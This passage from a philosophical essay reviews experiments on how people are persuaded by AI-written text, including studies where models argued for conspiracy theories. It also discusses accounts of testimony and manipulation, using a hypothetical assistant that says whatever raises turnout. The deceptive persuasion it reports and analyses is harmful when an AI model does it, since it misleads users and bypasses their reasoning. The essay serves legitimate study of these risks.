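The results don't show whether the readers were also trying to follow the reasoning. A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and most of these readers knew too little to judge the reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

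Relying on tone isn't always a bad method. The researchers could measure the probability each model assigned to its own answer. When they counted only the cases where the wording matched that probability, people's confidence corresponded more closely to whether the answers were correct. A reader who relies on tone can therefore do better or worse depending on whether a developer has made the model's tone match its chance of being right.

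### The same text under different names

Other researchers keep the text fixed and change who is said to have written it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points.

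Inattention doesn't explain this, because about 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Inattention is harder to rule out in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), an experiment on relationship advice. People preferred the AI-written advice whatever its label said, but 31 per cent of them failed a recall check.

The finding also holds for conversations. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a language model argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. They introduced the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and varied whether its tone was human-like. The model reduced belief in every version, with no significant differences between versions.

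Both experiments compared an AI with a human expert, and someone who believes whatever a competent source tells them would respond to both alike. The people who saw no label had no particular reason to doubt the source, and 70 per cent of them guessed what it was anyway. The results seem to count against the view that people's method is trusting the AI system, but they show only that it makes little difference whether people think the source is a machine or a person. To test whether people care how reliable the source is, researchers would have to tell some of them that it is often wrong.

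The label may also matter more when the argument is bad. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The fallacious ones averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI, but 3.35 when labelled as written by a human. People who saw comments labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less.

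Gallegos and colleagues may have found no effect of the label because their messages were evidence-based and had been corrected for factual errors. Nahar and colleagues measured how logical people thought a comment was, rather than whether they believed its conclusion, so the two results aren't directly comparable. There is also some evidence on the other side. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people who realised that an AI had written a health dialogue gave it an average credibility rating of 4.11, compared with 4.18 from those who thought it was a conversation between humans. But those people were guessing who wrote it and had not been randomly assigned a label.

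Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the style of the advice and the label giving its source. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online forum, with the same facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. Their 285 participants saw a correct label, a false one or none.

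Without labels, the planner's style did better than the AI's on eight of ten measures. The biggest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the situation. Correct labels made a significant difference on only that measure. A false label raised the ratings of AI-style advice by 0.42 standard deviations for both fit and overall quality, and had little effect on the other measures.

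So style can change how people judge advice even when the argument stays the same, while the name of the source affects their judgments less consistently. The styles differed in voice, structure and how they set out the reasoning, so we can't tell which of these differences affected people's judgments. The participants were also rating advice to a fictional person and had no money at stake.

### Conversations with the facts taken out

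The best evidence that people respond to arguments comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false.

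According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the journal *Science* warned readers in 2026 that the study's authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

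That study couldn't show why the conversations worked, because they combined a supposedly neutral AI, a friendly exchange and a lot of tailored evidence. The same three researchers separated these factors in *Just the Facts* (2026), with 2,193 people in two experiments. The table shows how far belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the main versions of the first experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
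|---|---|
| Much like the 2024 study | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed detectably from the first. In it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The effect was only about a third as large, even though the source was still a fluent AI.

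Bare denials also seem less persuasive than arguments. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI conversation that addressed their particular claims reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claims were incorrect did.

So for beliefs that people already hold firmly, the descriptions "trusting the AI" and "responding to fluent text" leave out most of what changes their minds. But the source may still matter. Pooling three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the conversation's effect was about 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. The comparisons in the table could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more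 than half of the full effect, so they might well have missed a modest effect of the warning about persuasion.

It also isn't clear whether people reasoned from the facts or were impressed by a paragraph full of names and figures, because the instruction to leave out facts removed the evidence, the citations and the precise detail all at once.

### When the model argues for a falsehood

One way to test which method people use is to have the model argue for something false. In *Just the Facts*, most of what people heard was presumably true, so a good reasoner and someone impressed by apparent evidence would have changed their beliefs in the same direction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper on conspiracies and AI persuasion mentioned earlier, reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans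 who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of these theories false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size wasn't significant. About 27 per cent of the checkable claims it made for the theories were false, compared with 12 per cent of those it made against them. People still rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

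We can use these figures to estimate how strongly being persuaded by an AI indicates that it argued for the truth. Suppose an AI is equally likely to argue for the true side or the false one. If we know only that it moved someone a little, we have learned almost nothing about which side it took, as with the skilled persuader whose likelihood ratio was 1.06. A big change of mind is stronger evidence. The AI moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a conspiracy, and 7 per cent when it argued for one. If we treat arguing against the conspiracy as the true side, a change that large has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. We should then be about 70 per cent confident that the AI was arguing for the truth, which is still far below Maya's 90 per cent mark.

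Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to argue for a conspiracy. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

The participants may still have been reasoning from the arguments. People can reason well from false premises, and the participants had little chance to check anything in the middle of a conversation. The results fit a description between style and argument, in which people draw conclusions from claims they accept without checking. On that description, the source of the claims matters too, as it did for Maya's quoted rule.

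Even checking might not have been enough. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes stopped arguing for the theory and argued against it. Its arguments against conspiracies still lowered belief by 11.0 points. But in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with the unrestricted models, belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments. A model can mislead people by selecting true facts, as Nadia's chatbot did with its five happy households.

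### Half a million claims about politics

Political persuasion studies are large enough to compare many ways of arguing at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

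The researchers told the models to use various strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and an emphasis on facts and evidence. Emphasizing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to the person added less than half a point.

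But when AIs made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to emphasise facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive, but there was no evidence that they were much less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make information up, and this didn't make it more persuasive. This is weak evidence that people resist fabrication, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiments on conspiracy theories are a better guide, since falsehoods were much more common in them.

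The political results support the view that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence. They don't show whether people weigh each claim or just get a general impression that the speaker knows a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI lost its persuasive advantage over human experts when researchers limited how much it could produce. But the limit also shortened its messages, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise confidence.

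At first sight, this conflicts with *Just the Facts*, where brief answers worked as well as long ones. The brief conversations contained about 18 claims instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, losing about 8.5 claims should have cost roughly 2.6 points. The brief version actually did 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better. So the political figure probably doesn't carry over to conspiracy theories, perhaps because one fact that answers a believer's own reason is worth several others. (The two teams also counted claims differently.)

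The studies agree more closely on how much conversation adds. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full dialogue. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had 66 to 71 per cent of the effect. In both cases, a single message produced most of the effect, so it is fair to apply these results to Maya, who read one paragraph and asked no further questions.

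### Why an average doesn't describe Maya

All these results are averages over groups, and an average can hide large differences between people. In *Just the Facts*, removing the facts cut the fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Perhaps everyone responds partly to facts, and each person moved about a third as far without them. But we would get the same averages if 65 people in 100 responded only to facts and didn't move without them, while the other 35 didn't need facts and moved just as far. If Maya had been in one of these groups, we couldn't tell from the averages alone which description was true of her.

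Asking people what convinced them provides a little evidence about which method they used. Most of those who changed their minds in that experiment mentioned the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise. But people don't always know what persuaded them, and they may cite good evidence because it is more flattering than saying the AI sounded confident.

A person's belief can also rest on several grounds at once. Suppose that 80 people in 100 believe a message with a trusted source and a good argument. If researchers replace the source with a doubtful one, 78 still believe it. If they keep the source but spoil the argument, 77 do. If they do both, only 20 do. Most people therefore needed at least one of the two grounds, and either was enough, but testing each ground separately would make it seem that neither matters. *Just the Facts* removed features one at a time, so it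 could have missed grounds that stand in for each other.

The opposite can happen when a belief needs both grounds. Maya may have accepted the postmark rule because she trusts the assistant, then worked out for herself what it meant for a ballot that arrives on the 6th. She wouldn't have formed the belief if either her trust or the rule had been missing. An experimenter who removed only one of these would credit it with the whole effect, whether it was her trust in the source or the rule in the argument.

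This difference affects whether her belief is well formed. If either ground would have been enough, one reliable ground will do, as Alston suggested, but if she needs both, both must be reliable. Suppose the assistant quotes rules correctly 90 per cent of the time, Maya applies them correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. She gets both steps right 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of the time. The combined process therefore falls below the 90 per cent mark that each step meets, unless she is sometimes right by luck.

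### An experiment that would decide more

A better experiment would vary the source, style and quality of the argument together, then remove one ground for a belief after people had formed it. Nahar and colleagues come closest to the first part. They crossed the source with the quality of the reasoning, but didn't vary the style or measure belief in the conclusions.

Participants could use several AI assistants to answer questions about the parking and library rules of towns they have never visited. The study would show each assistant's accuracy on similar questions as either 95 or 60 per cent. Answers would be either smooth and confident or clumsy and hesitant, and their arguments would either be sound or contain a mistake, giving eight versions of each answer. The sound and flawed arguments should have the same length and number of factual claims, so that these can't explain any difference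 in how participants respond. Every conclusion should be true, so that no participant leaves with a false belief about the rules.

After rating their confidence in all the answers, people would learn something that undermines one ground without showing that the conclusion is false:

- for the source, that the record on the screen belonged to a different assistant;
- for the style, that a program had set the tone at random;
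- for the argument, that the quoted rule comes from another town.

They would then rate their confidence again. Some answers would be followed by an irrelevant notice instead, to measure how much ratings drift without relevant information. The table shows what we should expect after an answer with a good record, a confident style and a sound argument.

| What the belief rests on | Source undermined | Style undermined | Argument undermined |
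|---|---|---|---|
| The source alone | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| The style alone | Holds | Falls | Holds |
| An argument that the person could check | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| An argument accepted on the source's word | Falls | Holds | Falls |
| The source or the argument, either being enough | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The last row is the reason to include a further correction that undermines both the source and the argument, because such a belief should fall only when both are undermined.

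Costello, Pelrine and colleagues have already tried something similar, for ethical reasons. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told people that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that the new beliefs were easy to reverse. But because the correction discredited both the source and the argument, and gave people new evidence against the theory, we can't infer which ground had supported the belief.

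We could use the proposed experiment to study individuals if each person answered enough questions. Suppose someone answers 60, 12 with each of the four corrections and 12 with the irrelevant notice. If the change in confidence typically varies by 20 points from one question to the next, the average over 12 questions has a standard error of 20/√12, or about 5.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8.2. A correction would therefore have to lower that person's confidence by about 16 points more than the irrelevant notice did before we could be fairly sure it mattered. This would reveal only strong habits, and it wouldn't show what any single belief was based on. But methods are repeatable, so a strong habit is a large part of what we are looking for.

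People may keep a belief after a correction because they had another reason for it from the start, or because they thought of a new one after hearing that the old one was bad. Asking for the second rating immediately after the correction would leave them less time to think of a new reason. Some people may also treat a bad argument as a sign that its conclusion is false, and become less confident than if they had never seen the argument. Researchers could check for this by comparing their ratings with those of a group that had no help from an assistant.

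With a small change, the same experiment could test how broadly people trust an assistant. Suppose people learn that an assistant's record on parking rules was wrong but learn nothing about its record on library rules. If they also lose confidence in what it told them about libraries, they were trusting the assistant in general. If only their beliefs about parking change, they were judging the assistant separately on each topic. Maya, likewise, might believe the assistant on any question or only on voting rules.

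## Whether the AI's own conduct counts in judging its influence

Experiments on persuasion show what readers respond to, but two AI systems can give readers identical words for very different reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an AI assistant about the race for sheriff in their county. Both read, in the same words, that the two leading candidates are within two points of each other in the latest polls. Each correctly concludes that the race is close.

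Ana's assistant looked up the polls and reported them. The company behind Ben's assistant wants more people to vote, so it tested thousands of messages and set the assistant to use whichever raise turnout most, whether or not they are true. People are more willing to vote when they think a race is close, so Ben's assistant tells everyone that their race is close, which happens to be true today.

If the method includes only what happens in the reader's mind, Ana and Ben used the same one. They took in the same words with the same attention and trust, and on a view like Lyons's nothing else matters. The method's success rate therefore applies to both of them.

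Suppose there are 100 such races, of which 30 are close. Ana's assistant calls 29 of those 30 close, along with one of the other 70, so it is right 97 per cent of the time when it calls a race close. Ben's assistant calls all 100 close and is right 30 per cent of the time. If only one reader in 50 uses an assistant like Ben's and the rest use one like Ana's, readers who believe a race is close are right 92 per cent of the time, so Ana's and Ben's beliefs both pass the 90 per cent mark we used for Maya. If half of all readers use one like Ben's, the rate is 45 per cent and both beliefs fail.

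If the method includes how the assistant picks its answers, Ana's belief passes at 97 per cent and Ben's fails at 30 per cent. Ben's belief is also unsafe, because one of the candidates nearly withdrew last week. If she had, the race would have been lopsided, but Ben would still have read the same sentence.

Someone who counts only what happens in the believer's mind as part of the method can accept part of this. Ben still has the same app on his phone in the close possible cases that matter for safety, so they can treat his assistant as part of his surroundings, like Russell's stopped clock, and say that he is justified but doesn't know. The remaining disagreement is about justification, and it matters for the two-part test, which accepts a belief that is either safe or reliably formed. Where assistants like Ben's are rare, his unsafe belief still counts as reliably formed, and so passes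 the test, unless the assistant's conduct is part of his method.

### Why the method might reach beyond the reader

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that when we believe what another person tells us, our method of forming the belief includes their testimony and the mental processes that produced it. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, sets out and criticises this "extendedness hypothesis".

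Goldberg uses a pair of cases much like Ana's and Ben's. One hearer believes a competent, sincere speaker. Another believes a speaker who is trying to mislead her but accidentally tells the truth. Philosophers on both sides agree that the second hearer doesn't know. Goldberg adds that she isn't justified either, because part of the process that formed her belief took place in the speaker's head and was unreliable.

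Goldberg compares testimony with memory. Suppose a woman remembers that a shop closes at six, but she originally only guessed this. Her memory may be excellent, but we don't call her belief well formed, because we count the guess as part of how she came to hold it. Goldberg thinks we should judge testimony the same way, since accepting reports leads to truth only if the reports are reliable.

Gerken points out that the woman made the bad guess herself, while the deceived hearer did nothing unreliable. Gerken also suspects that Goldberg has widened a category to suit his purpose. Reliabilists traditionally put memory and inference in a class of processes that start from the person's own beliefs. Testimony doesn't start from them, so Goldberg extends the class to any mental process whose reliability depends on an input from another process we can assess for reliability. But seeing might then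 belong to the class too, if we form beliefs from visual representations that our brains produce with varying reliability. That would be awkward for Goldberg, who wants to reject the comparison between testimony and perception.

The philosopher Frederick Schmitt offered a counterexample. A doctor seems to test you carefully for strep throat and tells you that you certainly have it, but he is guessing. Schmitt thinks you are just as justified in believing him as you would be after a real test. Goldberg replies that the only support for this verdict is that you couldn't tell the difference, and that a reliabilist who accepts the verdict weakens the link between justification and truth. Gerken thinks traditional reliabilists have better support for the verdict. Presumably they can say that believing doctors about medical matters usually leads to true beliefs, and that this is a strong enough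 link to truth.

Gerken considers another of Goldberg's cases his best. A speaker glimpses something familiar at a distance, in poor light and partly hidden, and reports in good faith what it was. She is right, but her glimpse was not quite good enough for knowledge. Her hearer doesn't know either, although this speaker and everyone else nearby are generally reliable. Goldberg argues that unlucky surroundings can't explain the hearer's lack of knowledge, so the speaker's weak glimpse must be part of the hearer's method. Gerken answers that a traditional reliabilist can say that this report was too weak to pass on knowledge and still call the hearer justified. Someone who uses a generally accurate AI assistant on a question where it happened to guess is in a similar position to the hearer.

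Goldberg (2024) continues to defend his side in *Testimonial reliance*, arguing that theories which explain justification entirely in terms of the individual hearer leave out important features of relying on someone's word. But it isn't clear that his hypothesis covers AI systems, because in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* he denies that our method extends into a mere mechanism, such as a clock. We would therefore have to decide whether Ben's assistant is more like a speaker or a clock. It produces sentences, as speakers do, but people disagree about whether anything inside it counts as thinking.

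We can avoid that question if facts outside the mind help determine which method a person is using, whether or not the method involves testimony, as Broncano-Berrocal and Thomas Grundmann argue. On this view, reading a working clock and reading a stopped one are different methods even if they feel the same, and Ana and Ben also use different methods.

This still leaves open which outside facts count. "Believing an assistant that says whatever raises turnout" has a success rate of 30 per cent, while "believing such an assistant about a race that is close" has a rate of 100 per cent, and both describe Ben equally accurately. Including the source gives us more descriptions to choose from, so it doesn't solve the generality problem, which Goldberg sets aside in his book.

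### The father at the hospital bed

The source can also matter if we ask only whether the hearer could easily have been wrong. Graham (2016) argues in *Testimonial Knowledge* that we gain knowledge from testimony if and only if we end up with a true belief on a safe basis.

Graham adapts a case from Robert Nozick in which a man visits his sick mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. The boy has serious health problems but is fine today, and his father knows it. If the boy were ill, or even dead, the father would still say he was well, to spare her. Graham concludes that she doesn't know her grandson is well, even though she heard it from someone who does. Ben is in the same position as the grandmother, because his assistant would have reassured him about the race in any case.

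The reverse can also happen. A creationist teaches evolution because her job requires it. She doesn't believe in it, but she has studied it enough to interpret fossils expertly. On a field trip, she finds a fossil and tells her pupils that it proves ancient humans lived in the area. They believe her, and Graham thinks they know that ancient humans lived there, because she wouldn't have said so unless it were true. The same reasoning lets us judge AI systems without settling whether they believe anything. For Ana's assistant, we need only know what it would have said about a different race.

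The account still depends on how we describe the basis of a belief. Pierre, a visitor to Chicago, asks the nearest passerby the way to the Sears Tower, and she happens to be the only reliable person in that part of the city. Graham says that Pierre doesn't learn the way, because his basis is what a passerby told him. As with Tom's thermometers, the verdict changes if we describe the basis as what this particular woman told him. The verdict on Ana's belief depends on the description in the same way if she picked her assistant at random from an app store where most of the others are like Ben's. Graham accepts that there is room for doubt in a related case, in which a man happens to buy the one honest newspaper in a country whose army has threatened all the reporters. He notes that on another reading the man does gain knowledge.

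### An x-ray classifier that looked above the shoulders

Ben's assistant is crude enough that anyone who asked it about two races might notice the problem. A system can also be accurate for a bad reason that nobody notices. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) describes a hospital that trains a program to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays, an example based on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. The x-rays of infected patients came from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The program learned to tell the collections apart, partly by how much space the image showed above the patient's shoulders.

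Suppose the program is nevertheless accurate in practice. It reports that a patient has Covid, he does have it, and his doctor believes the report. A better program that examined only his lungs would have given her the same report. Vandenburgh argues that the doctor's belief is probably justified, since the program is reliable, but that she doesn't know he has Covid, because the report depended partly on how he happened to be standing. The luck here lies in the process that produced the report, whereas Russell's man was unlucky in the clock he found.

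High accuracy doesn't remove this worry, since the factory worker who stamped every widget "OK" without looking was also highly accurate. Vandenburgh compares the x-ray program with a standard legal example in which a court knows only that one company runs 80 per cent of a city's buses. One of that company's buses is therefore likely to have caused a particular crash, but the court has learned nothing about the crash itself, and most people think it should keep looking for evidence.

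To test whether a program relies on the wrong feature, researchers can change that feature and keep the rest. DeGrave and colleagues created images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and their model did worse on them. Similarly, a program that recognises gulls by the water behind them will mistake a warbler placed in front of the sea for a gull. Testers could examine Ben's assistant by asking it about a race that one candidate is winning easily.

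It is tempting to conclude that a belief is unsafe whenever the system used an irrelevant feature, but Vandenburgh shows that this goes too far. Imagine a program that has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. The program uses y in its calculation, but y never changes the answer, so the answer is always right. What matters for safety is whether the irrelevant feature could have led to a mistake.

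Whether a program's reports are safe depends on its surroundings as well as on the program. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its reports can still be safe in a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, but in one with many SARS patients even its correct reports are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one of them. Vandenburgh suggests that we count a possibility as close if it is probable enough, given what the program reported. So if 1 in 500 of the patients it labels "Covid" has SARS, we might ignore the possibility, but not if 1 in 10 does. This makes safety much easier to measure, but it brings back the insurer's reference class problem, since the proportion might be 1 in 10 on one ward, 1 in 80 in the whole hospital and 1 in 500 across the city.

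Buijsman's idea of counting only cases with similar inputs needs a measure of similarity between situations, which is harder to define than one between image files. Comparing the images can't replace it, because nearly every pixel changes if a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, although the situation is almost the same. Two images can also be identical when the situations are very different, as when a hacker replaces a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's.

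The x-ray program is a good reason to look at how a system produces its answers. It doesn't show that those workings are part of the doctor's method, since we can say that her method was believing the screen and that the program determined what the screen would have shown. The two descriptions usually lead to the same verdict on whether her belief is safe.

### An honest assistant with a gullible reader

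Even if we agree on whose beliefs are well formed, we may still disagree about whether the AI influenced people legitimately, because an AI can behave badly while inducing a well-formed belief, or the reverse.

Felix uses the same assistant as Ana. It reports the polls accurately and warns him when they are old. But Felix believes whatever appears in a chat window, and he would have believed Ben's assistant just as quickly. If his method is believing chat windows, and most of those he reads are unreliable, his belief is badly formed, and the two-part test counts the assistant's influence on him as illegitimate despite its accuracy and warnings. If his method is believing this assistant, his belief passes at 97 per cent and the assistant's influence counts as legitimate, but the verdict on Felix then leaves out his gullibility.

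Clara uses the same assistant as Ben. She doesn't take its word for anything, so she opens the polling firms' own websites, checks the dates and sample sizes, and concludes from the polls that the race is close. She has good reasons for her belief, and it is safe because she would have found out if the race had been lopsided. The influence on her passes the test under almost any sensible description of her method. But the assistant treated her exactly as it treated Ben, and it would be strange if the company could defend its product by pointing out that some of its customers are careful.

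A defender of the test could reply that the polls influenced Clara's belief, and that the assistant only prompted her to look at them. That may be true, but then the test applies only to what happened to a reader's belief, not to what the assistant did. Judging the assistant's conduct requires another standard, and philosophers, companies and lawmakers have each proposed one.

### What readers would believe after seeing everything

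Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a statement by the beliefs it leads people to form, without asking what the system intended or how people came to those beliefs. He compares these with the beliefs that the same people would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that they had seen everything relevant that is publicly known and had taken enough time to think it over. He doesn't assume that they reason well or draw the right conclusions. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly reproduce with real people.

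On his definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the beliefs of the person it addresses further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to her choices. Suppose Ben was 40 per cent confident that the race was close, and would endorse 90 per cent confidence if he had studied all the polls. The assistant's sentence takes him to 85, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 5. But a statement can also move someone in the right direction and overshoot. If Ben had started at 80 and ended at 100, and would have endorsed 85, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 15, and the statement would count as deceptive.

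Tarsney doesn't have to name Ben's method, but the word "tends" requires a similar choice about which cases to count. The assistant's statement that this race is close tends to improve people's beliefs about it. Across all 100 races, however, the same assistant's claim that the race is close makes beliefs worse in up to 70. Tarsney's definition doesn't say whether to count other readers of this statement or other occasions when the system would make a similar one. If we count only readers of this statement, Ana's and Ben's assistants get the same verdict.

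A different problem arises when someone misunderstands an honest statement. Suppose Felix is 60 per cent sure that there will be a recount, and his assistant honestly tells him that the chance is 70 per cent, which is what he would endorse after studying the evidence. He takes this to mean that there will be a recount, and becomes certain. The gap between his belief and the one he would endorse has grown from 10 points to 30. If he tends to react like this, the statement counts as deceptive towards him, although it was accurate and carefully worded. We can avoid this result by asking how readers in general would react, but then we have to say which readers.

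Tarsney prefers what a person would endorse to what is true as a standard because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. Somebody would have to decide that if AI systems aimed to give people the beliefs they ought to have, and a system might then hide a vaccine's side effects to promote the correct belief that it is safe. But under his definition, a truthful account of the evidence is deceptive if it briefly shakes a man's confidence in a conspiracy theory that he would still believe after reading everything about it.

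He also rejects the idea that manipulation consists in bypassing someone's reason. A very trustworthy AI might lead people to wise beliefs without their deliberating at all, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He judges influence by whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection, and by that standard the influence on Clara was blameless.

Researchers could apply the standard by recording what people believe before and after reading a system's output, and what they endorse after studying the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for even one model, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of each. He therefore proposes that other AI systems check AI-written statements and add missing context. He also suggests that AI-written content carry a record of the model that produced it, the instructions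 it received and its full original output. That record would help more with Ben's assistant than any study of Ben's beliefs, because it would show the instruction to raise turnout even on a day when the answer was true.

### Judging what the influencer was trying to do

On other accounts, manipulation is a fault in the influencer, so the verdict need not depend on whether the reader is careful or gullible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys many of these. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator offers reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting.

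Such accounts are hard to apply to an AI system that may have no intentions. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm very like Ben's assistant, which tries out different content and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Its designers may not have intended or foreseen what it ends up doing. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative results. The last option is easier to defend if, as Marcia Baron argues, a person can manipulate through recklessness, by aiming to get someone to do something without caring how. The company behind Ben's assistant fits that description fairly well.

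*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) develops the idea so that it can apply to the system itself. On Klenk's account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain its form. The aim can be a function, like that of a "watch next" button, so nobody has to intend anything. Ben's assistant calls the race close because doing so raises turnout, not because it gives him a reason to believe it. It therefore manipulates Ben, Clara and every other user, however carefully they read, whereas Ana's assistant doesn't manipulate Felix.

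These verdicts are attractive, and they don't require any description of the readers' methods. But we still have to find out what explains an output. Klenk suggests comparing the system's output with what it would have produced if its function had been to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. On the day Ana and Ben ask their question, there is no difference, because a system designed to reveal reasons gave exactly the same answer. To show that Ben's assistant is indifferent, we have to choose other races to test it on. If the testers happened to choose only close races, it would look as good as Ana's.

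We also have to choose how broadly to describe the system's policy. Suppose the company behind Ben's assistant adds a filter that blocks false statements. The assistant now looks for the true sentence that raises turnout most. When a race is close, it says so. When it isn't, it mentions that a neighbouring county once decided an election by four votes. Its policy sounds respectable if we describe it as "saying only what is true", but if we describe it as "saying whatever raises turnout, within limits", it is still manipulative on Klenk's account, because turnout explains which truths it selects. His account does better here than a test of whether the user's belief in each sentence is safe, since every one of those beliefs would pass. The fault is in what the assistant leaves out, as with the heat pump seller's five happy households.

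Klenk admits that his account may classify too much as manipulation. Developers train language models to predict text, so the aim of revealing reasons may not explain any particular sentence a model produces. All generative AI might then count as manipulative, including Ana's assistant, and the term would no longer distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is a wrong of its own. According to the encyclopedia, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong, when it is, because it infringes some independent right. On her view, to show that the assistant wronged Clara, we would have to say which of her rights it infringed, and not only that it was indifferent to her reasons. The answer isn't obvious, since Clara ended up with a true and well-supported belief.

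### How a company and a law define manipulation

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models combines several of these ideas. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rule of thumb, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

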